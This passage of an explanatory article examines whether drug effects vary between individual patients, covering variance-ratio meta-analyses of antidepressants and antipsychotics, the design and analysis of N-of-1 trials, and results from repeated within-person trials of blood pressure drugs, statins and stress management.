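In *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) applied the formula to 169 placebo-controlled trials with 58,687 patients. Their best estimate of v was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.02. They found no clear sign that v depended on the class of drug or on how depressed the patients were at the start, although the estimate for tricyclics, an older class, was very uncertain. Munkholm and colleagues analyzed 222 trials with 61,144 adults and found a ratio of 1.00 for improvements and 0.98 for final scores. The two studies' results agree, but the studies aren't independent, because both selected their trials from the same collection of 522.

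Both teams think a nearly constant effect is the simplest explanation. They accept that varying effects could also produce equal spread, but only if the variation and the correlation happened to balance. This argument seems reasonable, and the formula adds some support. If ρ is −0.4, a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02 requires the standard deviation of effects to be either below about 0.4 points or between about 5.8 and 6.5, because moderate variation would have made the treated group noticeably less spread out. In the higher range, with an average benefit of only 2 points, the drugs would leave over a third of patients worse off than a placebo would. That is possible, but a psychiatrist who hopes that some patients benefit greatly despite the small average would also have to accept that others are harmed.

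Volkmann and colleagues conclude that the average effect is the best estimate of any patient's individual effect until someone shows that particular subgroups benefit more. This is a sensible default for a patient if we know nothing else about her, but it doesn't show that her effect is 2 points.

A third team at first reached the opposite conclusion. According to an NHS summary, Marta Maslej and colleagues reported in February 2020 that responses were 14% more variable with antidepressants than with placebo, based on 87 trials and 17,540 patients. An accompanying editorial welcomed this as evidence for personalized treatment. The journal retracted the paper that June. According to the retraction notice, as quoted by the website Mad in America, the analysis had used the wrong measure, and with a proper one the findings were "no longer valid".

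The measure was the ratio of the two groups' coefficients of variation, which are their standard deviations divided by their means. This ratio changes whenever a drug changes the mean, even if the drug affects everyone equally. In Munkholm and colleagues' simulated trial, the standard deviation is 8 in both groups, and the mean final score is 12.5 on the drug and 14.5 on placebo. The coefficients are therefore 0.64 and 0.55, so the drug appears to increase variability by 16%. Measuring improvement instead of final scores reverses the result. If patients improve by an average of 10.8 points on the drug and 8.8 on placebo, with equal standard deviations, the drug appears to reduce variability by 19%. Volkmann and colleagues found an 18% reduction when they applied this ratio to real improvement scores.

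Dividing by the mean makes sense if the spread grows in proportion to the mean. Volkmann and colleagues found that, across trials, a 10% higher mean went with only about a 1% higher standard deviation. Munkholm and colleagues add that dividing by the mean requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps, which depression scales lack.

The corrected version, Maslej and colleagues' *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (2021), covers 91 trials with 18,965 patients and estimates the link between mean and spread from the data. It found 2% more variability with antidepressants, which could easily be due to chance. Individual effects could still have a standard deviation of up to 16.1 points if ρ is strongly negative.

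### Antipsychotics

Robert McCutcheon and colleagues have published two analyses of 66 trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 17,202 patients. The two analyses reached opposite conclusions, as described by Howes and Chapman (Howes worked on both). In the first, outcomes varied significantly less with antipsychotics than with placebo, and the team inferred that the drugs have a fairly constant effect. The second, *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia* (McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, 2022), concluded that the effects vary widely. The spread of outcomes was the same in both analyses. The conclusions differed because the team had implicitly assumed in the first that the correlation, ρ, was not negative, while in the second they estimated ρ and put the result into Volkmann's formula.

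The second analysis estimated ρ in three ways:

- In one trial, 88 patients took a placebo for up to six weeks and could then switch to an antipsychotic. Treating the change after the switch as the individual effect gave a correlation of −0.62 with the change before it.
- A regression model predicted each patient's effect from age, sex and initial severity, which gave −0.32.
- Comparing the 66 trials with one another, those with more improvement on placebo had smaller average drug effects, with a correlation of −0.39.

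McCutcheon and colleagues used −0.32, the most cautious figure. This gives individual effects a standard deviation of 13.5 points on a standard symptom scale, around an average benefit of 8.6 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points, and another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would on placebo. With −0.62, the standard deviation rises to 23.3 points.

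A negative correlation is plausible, since a patient who would recover on placebo has little left to gain from a drug. The first analysis also suggested one, because it found a ratio below 1, which the formula allows only if ρ is negative. But the estimated differences between patients depend heavily on the size of the correlation. If v is 1 and effects vary at all, SD_te equals −2ρ·SD_p, so doubling the assumed correlation doubles the estimate.

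The three estimates of that size are weak. There is reason to expect two of the three methods to be biased towards a negative correlation, although McCutcheon and colleagues see none and find the agreement between the estimates reassuring. The first method and the comparison between trials both calculate the drug effect by subtracting a placebo result that is partly noise, then compare the effect with that same placebo result. Suppose a patient has an unusually good day when she switches from placebo to the drug, and scores 5 points better than normal. Her placebo response then looks 5 points too large and her drug effect 5 points too small. Even if scores only fluctuated at random around a fixed level, the first method would give a correlation of about −0.5.

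McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between trials has another weakness, because a pattern across trials need not hold across patients. Volkmann and colleagues had already warned that the pattern across patients could even run in the opposite direction. The regression model, which supplied the figure of −0.32, does not subtract each patient's own placebo result. But it predicts effects from only three characteristics, and McCutcheon and colleagues accept that others probably matter too.

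When outcomes are less spread out with the drug, the formula also allows two values of SD_te for the same v and ρ, and McCutcheon and colleagues used the larger. If v were 0.97 and ρ were −0.32, for example, the standard deviation of effects could be either 53% or 11% of the placebo group's standard deviation. The second analysis gives good reason to doubt the claim that antipsychotics have a constant effect, but its estimate of how much the effects vary deserves little confidence.

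### Other kinds of treatment

Psychiatric symptom scores are unusually noisy, so the pattern might differ elsewhere. Cortés and colleagues compared the spread of outcomes in 208 two-group trials from many fields, including nutrition, endocrinology and cardiology. More than half of the trials tested something other than a drug. On average, the variance was 11% lower in the treatment group than in the control group, so the standard deviation was about 6% lower. The difference was statistically significant in 40 trials, while chance alone would produce about ten such results. Outcomes were more spread out with the treatment in 14 of those 40 trials and less spread out in 26.

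Cortés and colleagues infer that tailored treatment may have a more limited role than people commonly assume. But most single trials are too small for their test. With 50 people in each group, the treated group's variance has to be about 78% higher than the control group's to count as different. If ρ is 0, that corresponds to individual effects with a standard deviation almost nine-tenths that of the control group's outcomes. The test would usually miss smaller but important differences between people. Their sample of trials may also be unrepresentative, since only 208 of 542 eligible articles reported enough information.

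The tendency towards less spread could have several explanations. Treatments may do more for the sickest patients, or patients who are nearly well may have no room to improve on the scale. A treatment may also work proportionally, like the paracetamol in Senn's simulation, which cuts both the mean and the standard deviation of headache durations by a quarter. Every headache shortens by the same percentage, so longer headaches shorten by more minutes. Cortés and colleagues suggest analyzing such outcomes on a logarithmic scale, where a proportional effect is constant.

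A few trials show differences too large to dismiss so easily. In one that Cortés and colleagues cite, some people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder did stretching and breathing exercises and others did not. Final symptom scores had a standard deviation of 3 with the exercises and 16 without them. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the individual effects had a standard deviation of at least 13 points. They also mean that ρ was almost −1, so the people who gained most were those who would have had the worst symptoms without the exercises. Someone deciding whether to take up the exercises doesn't know how bad her symptoms would be without them, though her current symptoms may be a rough guide.

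Comparing the spread of outcomes in the two groups can make large differences between people less plausible, as it does for antidepressants, or more plausible, but it can't identify the people who differ. Even if McCutcheon and colleagues are right that a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points from antipsychotics and another quarter would do better on placebo, a patient can't tell which quarter she is in from the averages and standard deviations of 66 trials. To find out, researchers would have to link the effects to characteristics they can measure before treatment or, where the condition allows it, give the same patient the drug and the placebo several times each.

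## How a trial in a single person works

In an N-of-1 trial (N is the number of participants), one person takes each of two treatments several times, usually in random order. The trial compares her weeks on a drug with her own weeks off it, rather than with other people's, so it can estimate the drug's effect on her.

Nobody can see both of her potential outcomes in the same week, so the estimate is an average over many weeks. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a conditional average effect, where the condition is everything lasting about the person. Her readings still vary with passing events, such as a thunderstorm during a measurement. The trial would reveal her individual effect exactly if only the treatment affected her readings, but blood pressure varies even when the treatment stays the same.

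The idea is more than a century old. In 1905, Cushny and Peebles reported on three sleeping drugs they had tried on patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo, an early example cited in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016). The patients took the drugs on several nights, with untreated nights in between, but not in random order. The statistician R. A. Fisher made the case for randomizing in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). In his example, a colleague who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first has to sort eight cups, four of each kind, served in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so she is unlikely to get them all right by guessing. In 1986, Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in Canada brought the design into clinical medicine with a trial in a patient who had severe asthma, according to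 *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published N-of-1 trials, according to *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025).

### The design, step by step

Suppose the user with high blood pressure wants to know what a drug does for her, and her doctor agrees that she can safely go without it for a few weeks at a time. They decide to compare the drug with a placebo on one outcome, her systolic pressure each morning on a home monitor. They plan six two-week periods in three pairs. Six is also the median number of periods in N-of-1 trials, according to *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024).

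In each pair of periods, she takes the drug in one and the placebo in the other, and a coin flip decides the order. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, considers this arrangement efficient because it compares periods that are close together in time. It also limits how much information is lost if she drops out. Chatters and colleagues point out that a patient who stops halfway through the order AAAABBBB has tried only treatment A, whereas a patient on the order ABBAABAB has tried both treatments after two periods.

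A pharmacist packs the drug and the placebo into identical capsules, so that neither the user nor her doctor knows which she is taking. Pairing makes this harder to hide, because if she works out what she took in the first period of a pair, she also knows what she will take in the second. Nobody can disguise a diet or an exercise program. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) explain in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that in such cases the person's knowledge becomes part of the treatment. Someone might do better on interval training than on walking partly because she finds it more motivating. That is a problem for a physiologist studying how exercise affects the body, but much less of a problem for a person choosing between the two, because she will know which one she is doing anyway.

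The drug needs a few days to take effect and a few days to wear off. The user therefore ignores the first week of each period and averages the seven readings from the second. Her (invented) results are:

| Pair | Taken first | Average on placebo | Average on the drug | Fall with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug | 150 | 145 | 5 |
| 2 | Placebo | 158 | 133 | 25 |
| 3 | Placebo | 154 | 139 | 15 |
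| **Mean** | | **154** | **139** | **15** |

Her pressure was lower on the drug in all three pairs, by an average of 15 mm Hg. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if the drug did nothing, the coin flips alone would still make it look better in all three pairs one time in eight. With six pairs, the drug would look better in all six by chance only one time in 64.

### Why a single switch can mislead

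Many people try something simpler. They record their blood pressure, sleep or mood in an app for a month, start a new treatment, record for another month, and compare the two averages. The app may hold 60 readings, but the person switched treatment only once, and the difference between the averages also includes the effects of anything else that changed at around the same time.

Suppose the user's pressure is falling by 0.1 mm Hg a day anyway, perhaps because the weather is getting warmer, and she tries a drug that does nothing. She divides 60 days into four periods of 15 days. The trend alone produces these results:

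| Order of the four periods | Apparent effect of a useless drug |
|---|---|
| None, none, drug, drug | Fall of 3 |
| None, drug, none, drug | Fall of 1.5 |
| Drug, none, drug, none | Rise of 1.5 |
| None, drug, drug, none | No change |
| Drug, none, none, drug | No change |

The top row shows the before-and-after comparison, which always counts the whole trend as part of the drug's effect. The other rows show the four orders that two coin flips can produce, and their errors average zero. A single order can still give an error of 1.5, but the typical error shrinks with more pairs, to about 0.4 with 12 pairs of the same length.

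The timing of the switch can cause another error, because people often start a treatment just after a bad reading. If the user's blood pressure averages 150 over the year and she starts the drug after a week at 156, her readings over the following weeks will probably be closer to 150 whether or not the drug works. This regression to the mean looks like a prompt response to treatment on the app's chart. Taking more readings after the switch doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise measure of her return to her usual level.

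Doctors make the same kind of comparison when they prescribe something and ask the patient a month later whether it helped. According to Piccininni and colleagues, these informal "trials of therapies" are prone to wrongly suggesting that a treatment works or that it doesn't, because of placebo effects, patients' desire to please and the natural course of the disease. A drug that slows a worsening disease can look useless because the patient still gets worse. *Personalized Oncology* (2025) concluded that a statistical test of tumor sizes before and after the drug fulvestrant was added to patients' treatment could not show how the addition had affected those sizes, since tumors grow at their own pace and the effects of earlier treatment may linger.

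### Why each treatment has to be given more than once

Randomizing the order within a single pair would remove the systematic advantage that a trend gives to whichever treatment comes second. But if the user had run only the first pair, she would have concluded that the drug lowers her pressure by 5, and if she had run only the second, by 25. Each difference is the sum of the drug's true effect on her and some noise, and she can't tell from a single difference how much of it is noise.

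The same is true of crossover trials in which many patients take each treatment once. Researchers have often used such trials to sort patients into responders and non-responders, but Konigorski and colleagues object that this design can't identify either group. They note that apparent responders commonly fail to respond when researchers repeat the comparison.

Taking more readings within each period helps only partly, because a cold or a stressful week at work can shift all seven of the user's readings together, and so shift their average. To learn whether the drug or something else that week lowered her blood pressure, she has to stop the drug, start it again and see whether her blood pressure falls again.

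Three pairs are enough to show that there is noise, but too few to measure it well. The user's differences of 5, 25 and 15 have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of their mean is 10/√3, or about 5.8. For a large sample, the 95% interval would extend about two standard errors either side of the mean. With three pairs, the multiplier is 4.30 because the estimate of the noise is so unreliable, and the interval runs from a rise of about 10 to a fall of about 40.

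Senn suggests using other patients' data to help estimate the noise. In his simulated asthma trial, pooling data from 12 patients reduces the multiplier to 2.08. If the same were possible here, and the pooled noise were also 10, the interval would run from a fall of 3 to a fall of 27. The estimate of 15 would still come entirely from the user's own readings. This method assumes that her readings are about as noisy as other people's, which is uncertain, but it is often better than relying on three differences alone. She could also continue to 12 pairs, which would cut the standard error to 2.9 but take 48 weeks in total.

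### When the design works and when it can't

Repeating the comparison makes sense only if the person is in much the same state each time. Piccininni and colleagues describe the ideal case as a chronic condition with fairly steady symptoms, and a treatment that starts and stops working quickly without changing the underlying disease. The person must also be able to measure the outcome in every period. Chronic pain and sleep problems often meet these requirements, as do some treatments that aren't drugs. *Two-Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta-Analysis of N-of-1 Studies* (Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that reminds people to exercise. Turning off the reminders does little harm, and their effect probably fades soon.

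An N-of-1 trial is poorly suited to testing whether a drug prevents strokes. Suppose a drug lowers the user's risk of a stroke from 4% to 3% a year. She would most likely have no stroke during a year-long trial, on either treatment, and would learn nothing. If she did have one, she could not return to her earlier state for the next period. She can use an N-of-1 trial to find out whether a drug lowers her blood pressure, but she needs evidence from groups to know how lower blood pressure affects her risk of a stroke.

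Surgery can't be reversed, and a cure leaves nothing to treat in the next period. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of comparing two vaccines that each provide lifelong immunity. Once a person has had the first, nobody can find out how she would have fared with the second. Slow outcomes can make a trial impractically long. HbA1c, a common blood test for diabetes, reflects changes over about three months, so six periods would take at least a year and a half. Konigorski and colleagues recommend group trials for such outcomes, and suggest measuring daily blood glucose instead in N-of-1 trials of exercise.

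*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) notes that education has a similar problem, because students can't unlearn a skill before trying another way of learning it. A student could still compare two ways of memorizing vocabulary by using a new list of words in each period. The lists would need to be equally hard, and practice with one method must not improve her results with the other.

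### Effects that linger and readings that depend on the day before

A treatment's effect may last into the next period. Researchers call this carry-over. Suppose the drug lowers the user's pressure by 12, and a third of that effect persists throughout the placebo period that follows. Her placebo readings are then 4 too low, and the drug appears to lower her pressure by only 8.

The simplest protection is a washout, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Its length depends on the treatment. For a trial involving alcohol, *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) assumes that carry-over lasts at most a day, because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. Daza describes a trial in which researchers tested how lack of sleep affected their own blood glucose. After each night of four hours' sleep or less, they slept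 at least six hours a night for two nights before starting the next comparison.

Going without treatment during a washout can harm a patient. The user avoided this by switching directly from one treatment to the other and ignoring the first week's readings. Researchers call this an active washout. It also saves time, because the old treatment wears off while the new one takes effect. Araujo and colleagues prefer a long enough washout of either kind to correcting for carry-over in the analysis. Such corrections depend on assumptions about how the effect fades, and a trial with only a few switches gives little information to check them.

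If researchers want to use all the readings, they have to decide how often to switch. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, worked out the best interval for a simple model in which a treatment taken on one day affects the outcome on K days, counting the first. They found that the best way to estimate the total effect of continuous treatment is to switch about every K − 1 + √(K − 1) days. For a pill that affects five days, this is 4 + 2, or six days. Switching every day would make it hard to tell the effect of today's pill from that of yesterday's, while very long periods would leave too few switches.

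Chatters and colleagues warn that people who rate their own symptoms may remember what they answered in earlier periods. Washing out the drug doesn't prevent this.

Even without carry-over, today's reading often resembles yesterday's. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and it makes averages less precise. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and fades steadily after that, the average of seven daily readings is about as precise as the average of three independent ones. A standard t-test, which compares two averages, treats the readings as independent. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that ignoring autocorrelation can make researchers find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

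In the sleep trial, a monitor recorded glucose about 100 times a day, but the trial had only eight periods. The first analysis found that short nights raised glucose by a small but statistically significant amount. This result disappeared when the researchers adjusted their model. A simple precaution is to average the readings in each period, as the user did, and compare the averages in pairs. This shows that she has three comparisons rather than 42 readings.

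### Combining personal and group evidence

Suppose large trials have found that the drug lowers systolic pressure by an average of 5 mm Hg, and the user's own trial gave a fall of 15. Both figures are evidence about her. The group average is precise but comes from other people, while the personal result is her own but noisy. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

best estimate = w × personal result + (1 − w) × group average

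w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

- τ (tau) is the standard deviation of people's true individual effects, meaning each person's average effect over many occasions.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise in one paired comparison.
- k is the number of pairs the person has completed.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the personal result towards the group average. If many people each completed a trial with k pairs, the weight w would be the share of the variance in their results that comes from real differences in how the drug affects them. Those differences contribute a variance of τ², and noise contributes σ²/k.

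If τ is 4 and σ is 10, then with three pairs the real differences contribute 16 and the noise contributes 100/3, or about 33.3, so w is 16/49.3, or 0.32. The user's result is 10 above the group average, and she should expect only about a third of that gap to be real. Her best estimate is 5 + 3.2, or 8.2. The next table gives the estimates for other numbers of pairs, with a personal result of 15 in every row but the first. The ranges assume that the real differences and the noise follow bell curves, and that the group average, τ and σ are known.

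| Pairs (k) | Weight on personal result (w) | Best estimate of the fall | 95% range for her true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | −2.8 to 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 6.4 | −0.9 to 13.7 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 8.2 | 1.8 to 14.7 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 11.6 | 7.0 to 16.2 |

With three pairs, her own result of 15 lies just outside the range. Telling her that her trial showed the drug lowers her pressure by 15 would probably overstate the effect, even though the trial was sound.

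Araujo and colleagues derive the formula and apply it to 12 simulated asthma patients who each complete three pairs. On average, the patients can blow out 189 mL more air in one second on one drug than on the other. The formula lowers the largest personal result from 348 to 218 mL and raises the smallest from 50 to 163 mL. It also halves the standard error for each patient, from 89 to 44.5 mL.

Their version of the formula has 2σ² in place of σ², because their σ describes a single measurement and a difference between two measurements has twice the variance. Senn warns that the two variances are easy to confuse. If the user mistakenly used the variance of a single period's average (50) instead of the variance of the difference (100), w would rise to 0.49 and her estimate to 9.9.

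The formula therefore combines group and personal evidence, and each further pair gives her own result more weight. When k is 0, w is 0 and the formula gives the group average, which is all that an AI adviser can offer if its only evidence is published trials. In this example, her own result and the group average count equally after about six pairs, and she would need 56 pairs for her own result to get 90% of the weight. Knowing her age, sex or other characteristics can improve the starting point, because the average for similar people can replace the overall average. τ is then the spread of effects among those people.

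The estimate depends heavily on τ, which measures how much the drug's effect varies between people. Three pairs with a result of 15 would give an estimate of 5.3 if τ were 1, meaning that the drug has nearly the same effect on everyone, and 11.6 if τ were 8. Two-group trials usually leave τ very uncertain, and a trial in one person can't measure it, so researchers have to repeat the comparison within each of many people.

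## What repeated trials within the same people have found

Researchers rarely repeat the same comparison within each of many people, because such trials are long and demanding for participants. One of the most thorough, in Sweden, compared drugs for high blood pressure.

### Four blood pressure drugs

Doctors can start treating high blood pressure with any of four types of drug, which lower it about equally on average. The PHYSIC trial, led by Johan Sundström at Uppsala University, tested whether the best choice differs from patient to patient. The researchers recruited 280 people with mildly raised blood pressure. Their systolic pressure averaged 154 mm Hg after two weeks on a placebo. Each person was to take lisinopril, candesartan, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, one at a time, and then repeat two of them. The order of the six periods was random, and neither patients nor staff knew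 which drug was in the capsules. Each period lasted seven to nine weeks, and at the end the patient wore an automatic blood pressure monitor for a day. The main outcome was the average systolic pressure between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m.

Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* that the repeats are needed for the same reason as in an N-of-1 trial. The researchers fitted one statistical model to everyone's readings. It separated drug-to-drug differences that recur within a patient from ordinary fluctuation and from differences that all patients share.

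*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports the results, which cover 1,468 treatment periods in 270 people. Patients clearly differed in whether lisinopril or amlodipine worked better for them, and in whether lisinopril or hydrochlorothiazide did. They also clearly differed when candesartan was compared with amlodipine or hydrochlorothiazide. But the researchers could rule out large differences between patients in how lisinopril compared with candesartan, and in how amlodipine compared with hydrochlorothiazide.

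The match between lisinopril and candesartan makes sense, because both block the hormone angiotensin. Amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide work quite differently, so their match is harder to explain. A patient whose blood pressure stays high on lisinopril would probably benefit more from switching to amlodipine than to candesartan.

Smaller differences may remain within the matched pairs. Before the trial, Sundström and colleagues simulated how often they would detect differences with 240 patients. If the effect of just one drug varied between people with a standard deviation of 7.5 mm Hg, they would detect the variation 82% of the time, but only 29% of the time if the standard deviation were 5 mm Hg.

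PHYSIC also compared the drugs with one another, not repeatedly with a placebo. It therefore shows that patients differ in which drug is better for them, but provides much less evidence about how much any one drug's effect, compared with no drug, varies between people.

### What choosing the best drug could gain

The researchers estimated from the fitted model that giving each patient the best single drug for that patient would lower systolic pressure by an average of 4.4 mm Hg more than a fixed choice. Healio's *Effectiveness of common blood pressure drugs varies widely* (2023) quotes their condition, "assuming the fitted model to be true". Lisinopril worked best on average at the doses tested, so giving it to everyone would achieve 1.3 mm Hg of the estimated gain, and personalizing would add the other 3.1.

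According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said the gain of 4.4 was twice the gain from doubling the dose of a first drug, and more than half the gain from adding a second one. But a doctor can double a dose today, and can get the 4.4 only by already knowing which drug is best for each patient.

Trying both drugs on each patient would achieve only part of the benefit of knowing which one works better for them. Suppose two drugs work equally well on average, but the true difference between their effects varies across patients with a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg (an invented figure). A doctor who knew which drug was better for each patient would lower average pressure by 3.2 mm Hg more than a doctor who gave everyone the same one. In planning the trial, Sundström and colleagues assumed that a patient's readings on a single drug vary with a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg. With that much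 variation, trying each drug once and keeping the one with the lower reading would gain only 1.4 mm Hg over giving everyone the same drug, and 36% of patients would get the less effective drug. Trying each drug twice would increase the gain to 1.8 mm Hg and reduce that share to 31%.

A full N-of-1 trial, with each of the four drugs taken twice, would last well over a year, which Sundström and colleagues consider too long to be practical. A patient could shorten it by testing only one drug from each matched pair. The alternative, which PHYSIC did not test, is to predict the best drug from characteristics such as age, genes or blood chemistry. Researchers aim to do this with blood tests and machine learning in HYPERMARKER, a trial of 400 people. It was due to finish at the end of 2026, according to a registry record on the website Syfrah.

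PHYSIC also did not show whether personalised treatment would make patients healthier. It measured blood pressure after about two months on each drug, and was far too small and short to measure any effect on strokes or heart attacks. The strongest claim about health in Uppsala University's *Personalised blood pressure treatment more effective* is Sundström's statement that patients can "probably" get better protection sooner. In an editorial quoted by The Hospitalist, Robert Carey of the University of Virginia called the findings "more theoretical than immediately practical" and asked for longer trials that follow patients' health.

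The gain in ordinary practice could also differ because PHYSIC tested drugs only one at a time, whereas most guidelines recommend starting with two. I.M. Matters (2023) adds that some patients did not take their drugs as directed. A patient who often skips a drug because of its side effects will seem to respond poorly to it every time, and the model can't distinguish this from a real difference in how the drug works.

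### Side effects of statins

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle pain or other symptoms that they blame on the drug. *N-of-1 trial of a statin, placebo, or no treatment* (Wood, Howard and colleagues, 2020) describes SAMSON, a trial of 60 people who had stopped for this reason after developing symptoms within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four contained a placebo and four were empty. Every day the participants rated their symptoms on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and they could stop that month's tablets if the symptoms became too bad.

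The mean score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Wood and colleagues compared the extra symptoms on placebo with the extra symptoms on the statin:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 ≈ 0.9

So placebo tablets produced about 90% of the extra symptoms that statin tablets did. This is a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect a treatment to harm them. The symptoms were real, and often bad enough that participants stopped their tablets early. This happened 40 times in statin months and 31 times in placebo months, according to Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *‘Nocebo’ effect explains 90% of symptoms in patients who quit statins*.

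The ratio of 0.9 is an average, so it doesn't mean that 90% of each person's symptoms came from taking a tablet. The statin raised the mean score by 0.9 points compared with placebo, but it could have added 0.9 points to everyone's score, or 9 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest.

Wood and colleagues originally planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the ratios. The average was 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. The interval was so wide because some people had almost no extra symptoms on the statin, or had fewer than with no tablet. For example, someone who scores 10 with no tablet, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on the statin has a ratio of 8. If the statin score were 9.5, the ratio would be −8. On the advice of an independent statistician, the team pooled everyone's scores before dividing, which gave a stable figure for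 the group but none for any individual.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again and 4 more planned to. That is encouraging, because all of them had stopped taking statins before the trial. But SAMSON had no comparison group of similar patients who were simply encouraged to try again, so we can't tell how many restarted because of the trial.

There was also no gap between one month's tablets and the next. If symptoms caused by the statin lingered into the following month, they would have raised scores in both the placebo and empty months, making the ratio too high. The cardiologist Francine Welty, who discussed the trial at a conference, pointed out that enrolling only people with early symptoms could have biased the result towards a nocebo effect. The result may not apply to people whose symptoms take longer to develop.

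A larger trial, StatinWISE, gave similar results. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, enrolled 200 people in England and Wales who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. They took atorvastatin for three two-month periods and a placebo for three, in random order, and rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 on each of the last seven days of each period. Among the 151 who provided scores for both treatments, symptom scores were 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a 95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. Eighteen people withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms during statin periods, and 13 did so during placebo periods.

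StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it could not measure the nocebo effect. Neither trial provides much evidence about the severe muscle damage that statins cause in about 1 in 10,000 people a year, because it is too rare to show up among 260 participants.

Herrett and colleagues also gave participants their own results. Of the 113 who completed the trial and received them, 17 (15%) had scored at least one point higher on the statin, and the researchers told them the statin might be contributing to their symptoms. They told the other 96 that it probably wasn't. Most people in both groups planned to restart statins (9 of the 17 and 65 of the 96).

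As with other cut-offs for responders, people can pass the one-point mark by chance. If the statin had no effect on anyone, and chance alone gave the personal differences a standard deviation of one point, 16% of people would still pass it. So some of the 17 may have received a warning because of chance. Three periods on each treatment are also too few to rule out a small effect in the other 96.

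### Whether people do better after an N-of-1 trial

An N-of-1 trial can measure an effect soundly without leaving the person any better off. To test whether these trials benefit the people who have them, researchers randomize people to an N-of-1 trial or usual care and compare the two groups.

*The PREEMPT study* set out to do this for chronic muscle and joint pain, using a phone app called Trialist. Each patient in the N-of-1 group chose two treatments to compare with the help of a clinician. These could be drugs or alternatives such as massage or meditation. According to Konigorski and colleagues, patients spent two to four periods of one or two weeks on each treatment and always knew which one they were using. The app reminded them which treatment to use and collected daily ratings. Afterwards, the patient and clinician discussed the results and agreed on a long-term plan.

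The main outcome was how much pain interfered with daily life. Among the 215 patients, the N-of-1 group did not do significantly better on this measure than the usual-care group. On secondary outcomes, the N-of-1 group did better, with patients more involved in decisions about their medication and using less of it. A follow-up analysis, *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, covers 87 patients who finished their trials and received their results. Their treatment preferences changed, but not always in the direction their results would suggest.

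Other tests have been no more successful. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* identified 12 such studies by the end of 2021, 8 of them with published results. Only one found a benefit in its main outcome, how acceptable parents found the drug methylphenidate for their children's attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That study wasn't truly randomized, because each child's group depended on which clinic the pediatrician had chosen. The largest study, I-STOP-AFib, recruited 446 people with an intermittent irregular heartbeat. Those in the N-of-1 group had fewer episodes afterwards, but this was a secondary outcome, and almost 30% of participants dropped out. Samuel, Wootton and Tyson (2023) note in *N-of-1 trials* that most of the studies recruited fewer people than planned and could have missed real benefits.

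*Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a trial in 212 people with high stress. Half used recordings to follow a schedule of mindfulness meditation, yoga and brisk walking, with two two-week blocks of each. Each person then received a report naming the activity that had reduced their stress most. The other half could use the same recordings however they liked, and their reports did not name a best activity. Everyone then chose one activity for the last two weeks.

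Stress fell by 0.50 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the N-of-1 group and by 0.31 points in the other group (p = 0.496). The standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.7 points in favor of the N-of-1 trials to about 0.3 points against them. This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Only 41 of the 81 people who received a recommendation and made a choice followed the recommendation. About 29 would have matched if their choices had been unrelated to the recommendations, because brisk walking was common in both the recommendations and the choices. Stress fell by about 0.7 points more in those who followed their recommendation than in the comparison group (p = 0.049). Goodwin and colleagues suggest that N-of-1 trials may benefit people who act on the results, but they warn that this unplanned analysis may be biased. People chose whether to follow the advice,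 perhaps because they already liked the recommended activity, so the comparison is not randomized.

Much of the advice might have been wrong, whether or not people followed it. Each recommendation was for the best of three activities, judged from only two blocks of each, and stress changes for many other reasons.

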